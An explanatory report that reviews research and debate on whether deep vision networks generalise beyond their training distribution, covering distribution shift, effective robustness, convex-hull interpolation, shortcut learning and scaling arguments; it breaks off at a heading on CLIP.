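# Do deep networks generalise beyond their training data, and why is it hard to learn vision without labels?

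## What it means for a pattern to be unlike the training data

Deep learning builds computer programs from examples. The program is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the network's outputs match the examples. Generalisation is the ability to give right answers on inputs that the examples did not include. Networks can clearly do this when the new inputs are of a familiar kind. People disagree about whether they can do it for unfamiliar kinds, such as a cartoon of a dog when all the training pictures were photographs, a chair lying on its side, or a puzzle whose rule appears nowhere in the examples. Some researchers expect networks to fail on these. Others think broader data and larger models remove most of the failures. Some think the missing piece is a good way of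 learning vision from pictures without labels, and some want engineers to copy biological perception.

### One distribution for training and testing

A network that sorts images of handwritten digits, for example, receives each image of 28 by 28 pixels as a list of 784 numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on, until the last layer outputs a score for each of the ten digits. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) writes the whole network as one function *f*<sub>θ</sub> from inputs to outputs, where θ stands for the parameters. Training repeatedly compares the scores with the correct label and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

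A low error on the training images is weak evidence that a network will generalise, because a large network can fit even random labels. In the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet and Watson (2025) shuffle the labels of the standard digit collection so that they no longer depend on the images. The network still fits the training labels, but does not improve on new images. Practitioners therefore fit the parameters on a training set and hold back two other sets. They use a validation set to choose settings such as the number of layers, and a test set for one final check. They need the test set because each round of tuning against the validation images leaks a little information about them into the model.

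All three sets normally come from the same collection. The training distribution is the range of inputs, with their frequencies, that the training examples come from, and the usual method assumes that the test inputs come from it too. If they do, the test score is a fair estimate of accuracy on further inputs from the same source, but by itself it doesn't show how accurate the network will be on inputs from elsewhere. Suppose every cow in the collection stands on grass. A network that detects grass can score as well as one that detects cows, because the test photographs have the same grass in them, but only the network that detects cows will recognise a cow on a beach. The grass is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) mentions a practical case in which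 health workers in Thailand found that classifiers for diabetic eye disease did worse in the field than in the laboratory where engineers had tuned them.

Test inputs that come from a different range than the training data, or with different frequencies, are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and the way they differ is called the distribution shift. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not. For example, the right label for a blurred image of a cow is still "cow". In a semantic shift, the classes or their meanings change, for example when an image shows an animal that is not among the possible answers. Most of the argument about vision concerns covariate shifts.

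Treating a current model's training data as a single distribution is a simplification, because developers train these models in several stages on different data. Outsiders often cannot see the data from the first and largest stage. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) therefore defines an input as OOD for a particular stage if it would be improbable under that stage's data, so the same picture can be OOD for one stage but not for another. Comparing models with people is harder still because, as Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, a person has no finite, controlled training set.

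### Learning with and without labels

In supervised learning, each training example pairs an image with a label, the answer that somebody has attached to it. Self-supervised learning, the main form of unsupervised learning in this report, uses images alone. The network learns to predict one part or view of the data from another, such as a hidden patch from its surroundings. This training produces a network that turns an image into a representation, a list of numbers that later steps use. Those later steps usually do need labels. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, for example, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) froze the networks they had trained without labels, then used labels to train a small second network to predict the answers from the representation. A network trained without labels still has a training distribution, which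 may contain only photographs, for instance.

### Five kinds of novelty

A corrupted image is a photograph with added noise, blur or artificial fog. The standard test is ImageNet-C, which applies such damage to photographs from ImageNet, the labelled collection of about a million training images in 1,000 classes on which most vision research once relied. Failures do not always increase smoothly with the severity of the damage. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which increases a shift in small steps, failures build gradually as snow thickens, but with a cartoon style most of them cluster around one point on the scale.

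A new style is a bigger departure for a network that has seen only photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 30,000 images of paintings, embroideries, origami figures, tattoos and toys depicting objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's creators had told their annotators to exclude such images. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, misclassified 7.9% of the ordinary photographs in those classes and 63.9% of the images Hendrycks and colleagues collected.

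An image can also differ from the training data in its viewpoint, such as when it shows a chair from underneath. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) tested 40 ImageNet networks on 100,000 images of 1,000 synthetic objects seen from awkward angles, and the best network reached 29.37% accuracy. A search procedure picked those angles because they cause errors, so the figure is close to the worst case rather than the average for odd angles.

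A test pattern can differ from the training data only in how it combines familiar features. For example, Schott and colleagues train on small hearts and large squares, then test on large hearts and small squares.

A test puzzle can follow a new rule even if its pairings are familiar. For example, each picture in a row of a training puzzle might have one more dot than the last, while in the test puzzle the number of dots stays the same and the dots rotate by a quarter turn. A network can also fail to learn a rule that all its training examples fit. Freeborn retells an experiment by Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, who trained a three-layer network on a small set of even numbers to return whatever number it received. It returned nearby even numbers correctly but gave nonsense for odd ones. We can infer little about today's large models from a network that small.

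Success on one of these kinds may not carry over to another. *ImageNet-D* (2024) tested training methods that reduce errors on ImageNet-C and found that, on synthetic images of objects made by an image generator, they did about as well as the plain baseline, or worse. Methods that protect against corruption also did poorly on the hard viewpoints. Hendrycks and colleagues cut ResNet-50's error on renditions from 63.9% to 53.2% by distorting the training images in varied ways. But when they trained classifiers on shopfronts in North America and tested them on shopfronts in France, error rates roughly doubled, and no such method helped much. There is some transfer between closely related kinds, since they found that performance on artificial blur tracks performance on real blurry photographs.

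These percentages come from older networks trained on ImageNet or similar collections. Li and colleagues report that recent models score close to the maximum on tests from that period. Performance is still uneven across kinds of shift, at least in systems that learn to control a simulated body from camera images. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one control policy (PIE-G) loses only a little more performance as changes of colour and background get harder, but a great deal more as the camera moves further. Two others, VRL3 and CURL, fail almost completely under the colour and background changes but keep more of their performance under the camera changes. The shifts therefore have no single order of difficulty, and a system can only usefully be called robust to a particular kind of shift.

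### Effective robustness

Accuracy on shifted images is a poor measure of robustness, because a network that is more accurate in general will also be more accurate on those images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% on the original test to 75% on the shifted test, and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted test, even though its accuracy drops by 14 points and the first model's by only 5.

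Their remedy begins with a set of baseline models, 78 networks trained on ImageNet with no special attention to robustness. They plotted each one's accuracy on the ordinary test against its accuracy on a shifted test and fitted a line. (The line is straight on rescaled axes that stretch the regions near 0% and 100%.) For ImageNetV2, a fresh set of photographs that other researchers gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, the fit was almost perfect. An ordinary test score alone guarantees nothing about other inputs, but across models of the same upbringing it can turn out to predict a good deal. Effective robustness is whatever accuracy a model has beyond that prediction:

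ρ(*f*) = acc<sub>2</sub>(*f*) − β(acc<sub>1</sub>(*f*))

Here acc<sub>1</sub> is the accuracy of model *f* on the ordinary test, acc<sub>2</sub> is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the fitted line. Suppose a model scores 76% on the ordinary test, and the line predicts 40% on the shifted test. If the model scores 60%, its effective robustness is 60 − 40 = 20 points. It still loses 16 points to the shift, but a baseline model with the same ordinary accuracy would have lost 36.

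Taori and colleagues used this measure to quantify how little robustness to synthetic changes carries over to ImageNetV2. Among networks outside the baseline group, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to cause errors. Hendrycks and colleagues objected to the wider conclusion that methods for improving robustness to synthetic changes are useless on natural images, and their results on renditions, such as embroidered dogs, and real blur are a fair counterexample. Both groups can be right, since ImageNetV2 and renditions differ from the training data in different ways.

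A high effective robustness can be misleading. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test of neighbouring video frames, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without that training. They stood above the line because their ordinary accuracy had dropped so far. The value also depends on which models set the baseline. If a model's training data contains drawings and the baseline models' data does not, the model can land well above the line on a test of drawings even though drawings are not new to it. Models trained on web-scale collections have since done far better on the classic shifted tests than ImageNet models did, but Li and colleagues raise this doubt about them because the collections already contain noisy and blurry images.

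### Do networks only interpolate?

Freeborn describes a "folk-theory" that deep networks are good at interpolation, filling in between known examples, and bad at extrapolation, going beyond them. In one dimension, if the examples are at 2 and 10, a new point at 7 requires interpolation and one at 15 requires extrapolation. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, gives the standard extension to more dimensions, where interpolation means that the new point falls inside the convex hull of the examples. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, where the weights are non-negative and add up to one. The hull of two points is a line segment, and the hull of three is a triangle.

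On this definition the folk theory fails. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. If *N* points and then one more are drawn uniformly at random from a ball in *d* dimensions, the chance that the new point lies inside the convex hull of the others goes to 1 as *d* grows if *N* is larger than 2<sup>*d*/2</sup>/*d*, and to 0 if it is smaller. At 100 dimensions the threshold is about 11 trillion points. ImageNet has about a million training images, each with 150,528 dimensions in the form the paper uses.

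Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, more than 99% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius, so almost every point is near the edge and lies farther out than all the others in some direction. A network therefore has to extrapolate even when the test images come from the training distribution, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes.

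Even if real images fill only a thin, curved sheet within the space of all possible pixel values, a new image can fall outside the hull of the training images. For example, the hull of any finite number of points on a circle is a polygon, and any other point on the circle falls outside it, however close its neighbours are. Balestriero and colleagues tested data on such curved sheets, and also tested comparing images by the network's representation instead of by pixels. For the second test, they took the 512 numbers that a trained ResNet-18 computes for each ImageNet picture and kept a random few. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images, but this fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

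This shows that the slogan "networks only interpolate" is false if taken literally. Hull membership is also a poor way to predict success, because networks answer correctly on huge numbers of ordinary test images outside the hull. The looser claim, that networks do well on what resembles their training examples and badly on what does not, could still be true. Images outside the hull can be close to it or far away, and *Over-parameterization* (2022), which agrees that all test images in its classification tasks fall outside, describes the extent as "significant yet limited". Chollet and Watson also use "interpolate" to mean moving along the curved sheet, from one recognisable 4 to another through a series of recognisable 4s, and they expect this to work only close to the examples. This differs from averaging the pixels of two digits, which usually produces no digit at all. A point can lie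 between its neighbours on the sheet and still be outside the hull, just as the new point on the circle lies between its neighbours but outside the polygon.

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) tested the looser claim. He compressed the last hidden layer of small image classifiers from 128 numbers and found that 8 or even 4 were enough to preserve their accuracy. In that compressed space, most test images lay inside the training hull. This part of the reply is weak, since with tens of thousands of training points in so few dimensions, nearly any point would fall inside. Balestriero and colleagues had also warned that compression can make outside points look like inside ones. Bonnasse-Gahot's other finding is stronger. With 16 numbers, about half the test images fell inside the hull, which allowed a fair comparison, and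 distance to the nearest training example predicted errors better than whether an image was inside the hull. The networks were small and the images simple (digits and tiny photographs), so the result may not hold at scale.

Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, each under its own definition. Balestriero and colleagues called for geometric definitions that better match how well networks generalise. The convex hull doesn't separate images that networks handle well from those they handle badly. A new photograph of a dog and an embroidered dog will both almost certainly lie outside the hull of ImageNet's photographs, yet ResNet-50 went wrong about eight times as often on renditions, such as embroidery, as on photographs.

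## The view that deep networks fail outside their training data

Some researchers think that deep networks work well only on inputs similar to their training examples, and that more data and larger models widen this range but don't remove the limit. They include the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus; François Chollet, who wrote the Keras software for building neural networks; the vision researchers Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu; and the essayist Yarrow Bouchard. Most of the supporting experiments date from 2016 to 2021 and used networks much smaller than today's. Later networks have overcome some of the failures.

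### Three arguments for a limit

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, lists ten weaknesses of the technique, such as its need for huge numbers of examples and how easily people can fool it. He argues that many of them arise because networks can interpolate between known examples but "start to break down on cases further out in the periphery".

His 1997 experiment with even numbers shows how this can happen. The network received and returned each number in binary, with one unit per digit. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so no training example required a 1 in the last place. Given 15 (1111), the network returned 14 (1110). Adding units or layers made no difference. Marcus accepts that engineers have solved one problem of this type. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so what it learns about an object on the left also works on the right. But this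 only covers changes of position, and in 2018 he saw "no general solution within deep learning" for other problems of this type.

In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes a trained model as an "interpolative database". Training stores patterns and small programs in the parameters, and each input works like a query that retrieves the closest match or a blend of several. The parameters stay fixed after training, so the model cannot add anything that a new situation requires. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that 10 kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. "They weigh the same" is the right answer to a trick question, common on the internet, that compares one kilo of each. Chollet also notes that a network trained on ImageNet will label a leopard-print sofa as a leopard.

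Chollet calls this local generalisation. Networks can handle new camera angles or lighting if these varied widely in the training data, whereas people can also cope with situations that nobody prepared them for. He thinks making models tens of thousands of times larger has not reduced the problem. But he makes an exception for systems that search for a solution, or adjust themselves, while they work on a test problem. Such systems have solved many of his ARC puzzles since late 2024. His argument therefore applies to models that answer by retrieval alone, and today's leading models do more than that.

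Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, expect that no dataset will ever be large enough to represent real scenes, because there are too many possible images. Suppose a graphics program draws a single object, with 13 settings for the camera position, the lighting, the object's surface and so on. If each setting can take 1,000 values, the program can draw 1,000<sup>13</sup> = 10<sup>39</sup> different images. A person who takes in 30 images a second sees about 10<sup>9</sup> in a year. Real scenes vary even more, because they contain many objects that partly hide one another. The combinations missing from a dataset can be the ones that matter most, such as a baby sitting in the road. Yuille and Liu expect less trouble in fields like medical imaging, where the pancreas is always close to the duodenum.

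The count proves little by itself. A learner doesn't need 10<sup>39</sup> examples if it can learn the effect of lighting separately from the effect of viewpoint, and people clearly learn from far fewer. The argument also depends on the claim that networks don't separate these factors, which Yuille and Liu treat as an open question, though they are pessimistic. In one of their examples, a detector scored 1.0 at finding a computer-drawn sofa with the camera raised by 30 degrees, but only 0.1 from the same side with the camera raised to 60 degrees. In another, researchers pasted a guitar into a photograph of a monkey in the jungle, and a network labelled the monkey as a person and the guitar as a bird, presumably because people carry guitars and jungles contain birds.

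### Shortcuts

The usual explanation for such failures is shortcut learning. Two rules, such as detecting grass and detecting cows, may give the same answers on all the training examples. They then have the same training error, so the error does not distinguish the rule the engineers intended from the other. The network may learn whichever rule is easier, or a mixture. As Schott and colleagues describe the hypothesis, networks learn statistical relationships that happen to hold in the data, when they would need to learn the mechanisms that produced it.

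In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 to tell whether an image contained a closed outline. Each image had a main line of three to nine straight segments, either open or closed, and several shorter lines as distractors. The network reached 99.95% accuracy on new images of the same type. It also generalised to curved outlines and to outlines with more segments than any in training. But when the researchers changed the thickness or colour of the lines, its accuracy fell almost to chance.

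They then trained a second network, BagNet-33, which processes an image only as separate patches of 33 by 33 pixels and so cannot follow a line all the way round. It still scored close to 90%. The distractors all had long segments, so a short segment with a loose end could only belong to an open main line. The researchers had accidentally created a clue that was visible within a small patch.

ResNet-50 does not seem to have relied on the same clue, because it did well on images with shorter distractors, where BagNet-33 failed. Funke and colleagues therefore knew that the task had a shortcut and that ResNet-50 failed on some variants, but they couldn't say what rule it had learned. Shortcut explanations often have this weakness. It is easy to blame a shortcut after any failure, but doing so explains little unless somebody identifies the feature and shows that changing it changes the network's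 answers.

### Noise, sketches and texture

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared three ImageNet networks with people on twelve kinds of image distortion. In almost 83,000 trials, volunteers saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair or truck. The networks did about as well as people when the colours were removed or altered, slightly worse at low contrast, and much worse with noise, blur and rotation. When the noise was strong, one network, ResNet-152, labelled nearly everything as a bottle.

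The researchers then trained new networks on distorted pictures. Each network beat people on the distortion it had trained on, so the network's design did not prevent it from recognising noisy pictures. But the skill hardly transferred to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel's brightness by a random amount. The two types of noise look much alike to a person. Training on more distortions did not solve the problem. Networks trained on every distortion except one of these two types of noise scored only 11% to 14% on the one left out. Chance was 6.25%, and a network trained on the missing noise scored over 70%.

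These networks learned from roughly a fifth of ImageNet and a handful of distortions, so one can reply that the training was too narrow. Networks trained on richer mixtures have done better. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, found that training on varied distortions helped networks recognise objects in paintings and embroideries. A related objection is that people have had a lifetime of practice with rain, fog and darkness. Geirhos and colleagues answer that their volunteers still recognised the objects, although they had never seen many of the exact distortions in the test.

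An informal test from 2016 suggests one reason why networks had trouble with unfamiliar pictures. A blogger drew four cats, ranging from a few strokes to a fairly careful copy of a photograph, and tested two ImageNet networks and a commercial recognition service on them. The systems mostly failed to recognise the cats. For the best drawing, ResNet-50 gave "dalmatian" a probability of 74% and "Egyptian cat" 4%, while the commercial service listed "cat" seventh. The blogger also cut up a photograph of a cat and moved the pieces apart, and ResNet-50 gave "tabby" a probability of 91%. A few drawings by one person cannot give an error rate, but the contrast suggests that the network was recognising fur and made little use of the outline.

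Robert Geirhos and other colleagues followed this up in 2019 with images in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. From the answers they calculated a shape bias:

shape bias = *S* / (*S* + *T*)

Here *S* is the number of answers that match the shape and *T* is the number that match the texture. If a network answers "cat" for 20 such images, "elephant" for 60 and something else for 20, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%. The formula leaves out the last 20 answers, so a network can have a high shape bias and still recognise few of the images.

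Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs relied more on texture than on shape. Researchers repainted the training photographs in the styles of various paintings, which made texture useless for predicting the label. Funke and colleagues report that this made networks better at recognising distorted images, and that later work also found a benefit for common corruptions such as noise and blur. They doubt that it would help against adversarial attacks. The experiment is good evidence for the shortcut explanation, because changing the feature that predicted the label also changed the networks' behaviour. It is also evidence against the view that the preference for texture is a permanent property of deep networks, and later models trained on broader data rely much more on shape.

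### Same or different

Other experiments tested whether networks could learn an abstract relation. In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) trained nine small convolutional networks on each of 23 puzzles made of simple black outlines. Some puzzles depended on position, such as whether the largest of three shapes was in the middle, and others on whether two shapes were the same. The networks learned many of the position puzzles well but did consistently worse on the same-different ones. On the hardest, in which one shape could be a mirror image of the other, the best network was hardly above chance after a million examples, while people had needed only about six.

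The puzzles differed in other ways too, so Ricci and colleagues designed a fairer comparison. They placed small black-and-white patterns on a blank background and used the same images for two tasks. The first task was to classify the patterns as side by side or one above the other, and the second was to detect whether any two were identical. A network trained on 20 million images always learned the position task quickly. On the same-different task, its accuracy fell as the images got larger, and once they were more than 60 pixels wide, over half of the training runs never rose above chance. Making the patterns larger did not change the results.

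Ricci and colleagues suggest that the networks solved the task by learning filters that subtract one region of the image from another, so that identical patterns cancel out. Such a filter works for any pair of patterns but only for one relative position. A larger image allows many more relative positions, so it needs more filters. If this is right, the networks learned a list of arrangements rather than a general rule for sameness.

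The failure depended heavily on the network. The networks that Ricci and colleagues trained on the outline puzzles had at most six convolutional layers and started from random parameters. Funke and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and gave it 28,000 examples of each of the 23 puzzles, and it reached high accuracy on all of them. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* also reports that deep ResNets exceed 99% accuracy on one of the same-different puzzles, while the shallower AlexNet stays at chance. Ricci and colleagues had suggested that visual reasoning might need feedback connections like those in the brain, but these results show that the puzzles can be solved without them.

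When trained on only 1,000 examples, ResNet-50 was still worse at same-different puzzles than at position puzzles. According to *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, people are not clearly better at either type. Funke and colleagues think such comparisons between people and networks are unfair, because adults have spent their lives looking at things. That is reasonable for adults, but Ricci and colleagues cite an experiment in which newborn ducklings, with almost no visual experience, learned the idea of sameness from one example. Evolution may have given the ducklings a head start, though.

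High accuracy on new puzzles of a familiar type does not show that a network has learned the relation, as the closed outlines showed. *SpatialSim* describes work by Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers, who found that networks trained on same-different tasks failed when low-level features of the images changed. But in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) had more success with some transformers, a newer type of network that compares all parts of its input with one another. After training on large image collections and then on same-different examples, these transformers were almost perfectly accurate on images unlike those examples. They generalised best when the examples were abstract shapes with no colour or texture, perhaps because such shapes leave fewer shortcuts available.

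### Values outside the training range

Schott and colleagues tested how well networks could read familiar properties, such as size, position and colour, from images, without adding noise or changing the style. The images came from four collections, the most realistic of which consisted of photographs of objects on a robot's finger. In one test, they removed the highest values of each property from the training data, so a network might train on small and medium hearts and then have to give the size of a large one. They trained more than 2,000 models using 17 methods, some of which used labels. Three of the networks had already trained on ImageNet or its larger version.

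All the methods did badly on values beyond the training range, and in much the same way. Schott and colleagues measured this by comparing two distances from the training average:

*r* = |prediction − average| / |true value − average|

If the average size in training is 3, the true size is 8 and the network answers 5, then *r* is 2/5, or 0.4. A correct answer gives 1. Almost all values of *r* were below 1, so the networks' guesses were too close to the training average. On three of the four collections, the predictions of different networks correlated positively with one another and negatively with the truth. This resembles the error of Marcus's network, which returned 14 for 15, because there too the test required an answer that no training example had required.

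When only one property was outside its training range, the networks still predicted the others accurately. For example, they could find the position of a heart of unfamiliar size. In a collection of computer-drawn rooms, they also did well on new combinations of properties and on values between those seen in training, but not on values outside the training range. Schott and colleagues suspect that this collection was easier because the wall, floor and object were always in about the same place, so a network could get each colour from a fixed spot.

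Narrow data is harder to blame here, because the networks pretrained on ImageNet failed as well. But all of their parameters then changed during further training on one small collection, in which no answer exceeded a certain value. We can learn from the experiment what ordinary training does under that condition, but not how a general-purpose model would judge the size of a heart.

### Unfamiliar to whom?

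The broader reply to all these experiments is that they compared networks with people unevenly. Kubilius, Kar and colleagues (2018), in *Can Deep Neural Networks Rival Human Ability to Generalize*, tested this by including some pictures that were new to both the people and the network. People saw an image for a tenth of a second and chose between two possible objects. For the network, the researchers used a simple classifier to sort the representations from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 into ten categories. They trained this classifier only on ordinary photographs and realistic computer-made images.

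The network matched people on most of the altered images, including ones with shuffled blocks, swirls or silhouettes. People did better on blurred images and outlines. They also did better on sketches, cartoons and line drawings, which people see all their lives and ImageNet mostly lacks. So the network fell furthest behind people where they had relevant experience that it lacked, as one would expect if narrow data were the main problem.

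Kubilius and colleagues then retrained the classifier on pictures of every style. With only 330 training images, it matched or slightly outperformed people on all the styles. The ImageNet network's representation must already have separated cartoon bears from cartoon dogs, and the failure was only in the final classification step. But the new classifier was trained on labelled cartoons, so cartoons were no longer a new style for it. The result shows that the failure was easy to repair once someone knew about it and had examples.

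These findings look more favourable to networks than those of Geirhos and colleagues, but the tests differed. Choosing between two objects is easier than choosing among 16, and Kubilius and colleagues did not test added noise, where Geirhos and colleagues found some of the largest gaps. The network also seems to have relied on the background more than people did, both in ordinary photographs and in altered versions of them, which may have inflated its scores.

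Sometimes the test itself produced the apparent failure. Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped and shrunk photographs until people could no longer recognise them. The share of people who answered correctly dropped by 71 percentage points between the smallest recognisable version and the next one down. The drop for computer models on the same crops was only 14 points, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked features critical for recognition. Funke and colleagues repeated the procedure but used a network's answers, rather than people's, to choose where to crop. The network's confidence in the right answer then fell by 99 points. It was as sensitive to a small loss of detail as people were, but to different details.

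### Has there been progress?

The best networks no longer show several of the original failures. The clearest case is same-different puzzles. Another is the older tests of damaged images, though Li and colleagues question what web-scale training data contains. Chollet had long said that larger models alone would not solve his puzzles. At the end of 2024, he described the results of OpenAI's o3 model as the first signs of genuine fluid intelligence, by which he means the ability to deal with new problems.

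In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Bouchard (2025) nevertheless maintains that large language models have made no progress on generalisation. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can think and learn as well as a person.) In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) argues that intelligence is the ability to learn quickly from little data, so a large stock of slowly learned skills doesn't amount to intelligence, however useful. To show how fragile those skills can be, Bouchard cites a test with computer models of objects such as folding chairs. AI systems correctly named 99.6% of the objects in their usual position but only 67.1% in unusual ones, such as upside down, while people did equally well on both.

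A reader objected that "no progress" was too strong, since o3 had reached human level on puzzles that give only a few examples of each rule. The reader added that GPT-3 would have failed these puzzles with any amount of computing time. Bouchard conceded that every deep network since 2012 has generalised to a very limited extent, and that in a technical sense almost any improvement in AI is an improvement in generalisation. But Bouchard compared such gains to climbing a tree to reach the Moon, which brings the climber closer but can never get them there.

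That concession gives up the literal claim and leaves only a prediction that present methods will stop short of human ability. Higher scores can't refute this prediction, because scores can rise even if the methods eventually stall. Bouchard distrusts most benchmarks as measures of intelligence and would rather judge AI by its economic performance, though he admits that this test is too harsh to detect early progress.

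## The view that broader data and larger models remove most failures

Other researchers accept that particular networks fail in most of these ways, but blame the training data. A network trained on ImageNet, for example, may fail to recognise a drawn cat only because ImageNet lacked drawings. If so, the solution is more varied data and models large enough to learn from it. Datasets and models have usually grown together, which makes it hard to tell how much each has contributed.

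### The bitter lesson

The general argument for scale comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that can use more computing power eventually perform best. Building human knowledge into a program helps at first, but progress then levels off. As computing gets cheaper, a simpler method that uses more of it overtakes the program. For example, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess, and the same pattern occurred in Go 20 years later.

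Sutton sees the same pattern in vision. Early programs looked for edges, tube-like shapes called generalised cylinders, or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small image patches. Deep networks replaced all of these and kept only convolution and a few built-in invariances. He thinks researchers should also stop building in ideas about space, objects or symmetry, and build in only methods that let a system discover such things for itself.

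This argument rests on the history of which research strategies succeeded. The rules of chess are the same in every game, so a victory at chess is little evidence of how a system will handle unfamiliar kinds of input. At most, the history is a reason to expect scale to work better than fixes designed by hand for each type of failure.

Robert Geirhos, who ran the noise experiments of 2018, now cites the bitter lesson in his part of *Visual General Intelligence*, a white paper by Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues (2026). He sees no reason why vision models should stop benefiting from larger size and more diverse data. But he adds that the training task must be hard. A classifier can use a shortcut, such as detecting grass to predict "cow", whereas a model that generates video has to get the cow, the grass and the shadows right. Yuki Asano, another contributor, is less convinced. He wants systems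 that keep learning from what they see, and doubts that a bigger transformer trained with current methods will do so.

### Accuracy on the line

The first large surveys gave only modest support to the case for broader data. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. Of these, 86 were trained or designed specifically to be robust, but hardly any of the 86 did better on natural shifts than their ordinary accuracy predicted. Most of the exceptions among the accurate networks had trained on far more data, and even their gains were small. On ImageNetV2, the new set of photographs gathered by ImageNet's procedure, a network trained on a billion Instagram images scored 1.5 points higher than its ordinary accuracy predicted, while one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection scored 0.23 points lower than predicted.

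When Taori and colleagues cut the training data from all of ImageNet to as little as one thirty-second of it, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. Reducing the number of classes did not change it either. Extra data from other sources helped much more on renditions such as paintings and toys than on ImageNetV2, because ImageNetV2 contains little that ImageNet lacks. The best network on renditions was 29.1 points above the line, although the benefit again varied a lot between networks.

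In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the survey to more than 3,000 models and to tasks such as classifying satellite images. They used *R*<sup>2</sup> to measure how well a straight line fits the results, with 1 meaning that every model falls exactly on the line. *R*<sup>2</sup> was 0.997 for a remake of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 0.984 for satellite images taken in later years than the training images. Much older methods, such as copying the label of the most similar training image, fell on the same line as deep networks. Changing a network's size, its training time or the number of training images only moved it along the line.

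A simple mathematical model shows how such a line can arise. Suppose there are two classes, each a round cloud of points in *d* dimensions, and a classifier that separates them with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their spread by γ, and also moves the centres along a random direction. Miller and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

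Φ<sup>−1</sup>(acc<sub>2</sub>) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ<sup>−1</sup>(acc<sub>1</sub>)

Here acc<sub>1</sub> and acc<sub>2</sub> are the accuracies before and after the shift, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 95% accuracy before the shift has about 88% after it, and one with 99% has about 95%. The approximation improves as *d* grows, because in many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to whatever the classifier measures.

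The proof assumes that the classifier's training was independent of the direction of the shift. If extra training data carry information about that direction, the classifier can lie above the line. Under this model, broad data might therefore help, but only if they contain information about the shift to come.

Real shifts don't always produce a linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. Miller and colleagues trained networks to detect tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals and tested them on slides from a new one. Networks with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new slides. For CIFAR-10 images with added random noise, *R*<sup>2</sup> was only 0.44. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship,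 so that models with better ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data.

Pretraining on ImageNet also had uneven effects. Pretrained classifiers of wildlife photographs fell on a different line from those trained from scratch, but pretrained classifiers of satellite images stayed on the same line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet has pictures of objects from more angles than wildlife cameras capture, which helps classifiers with photographs from cameras in new places. That variety is less useful for satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead.

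### CLIP

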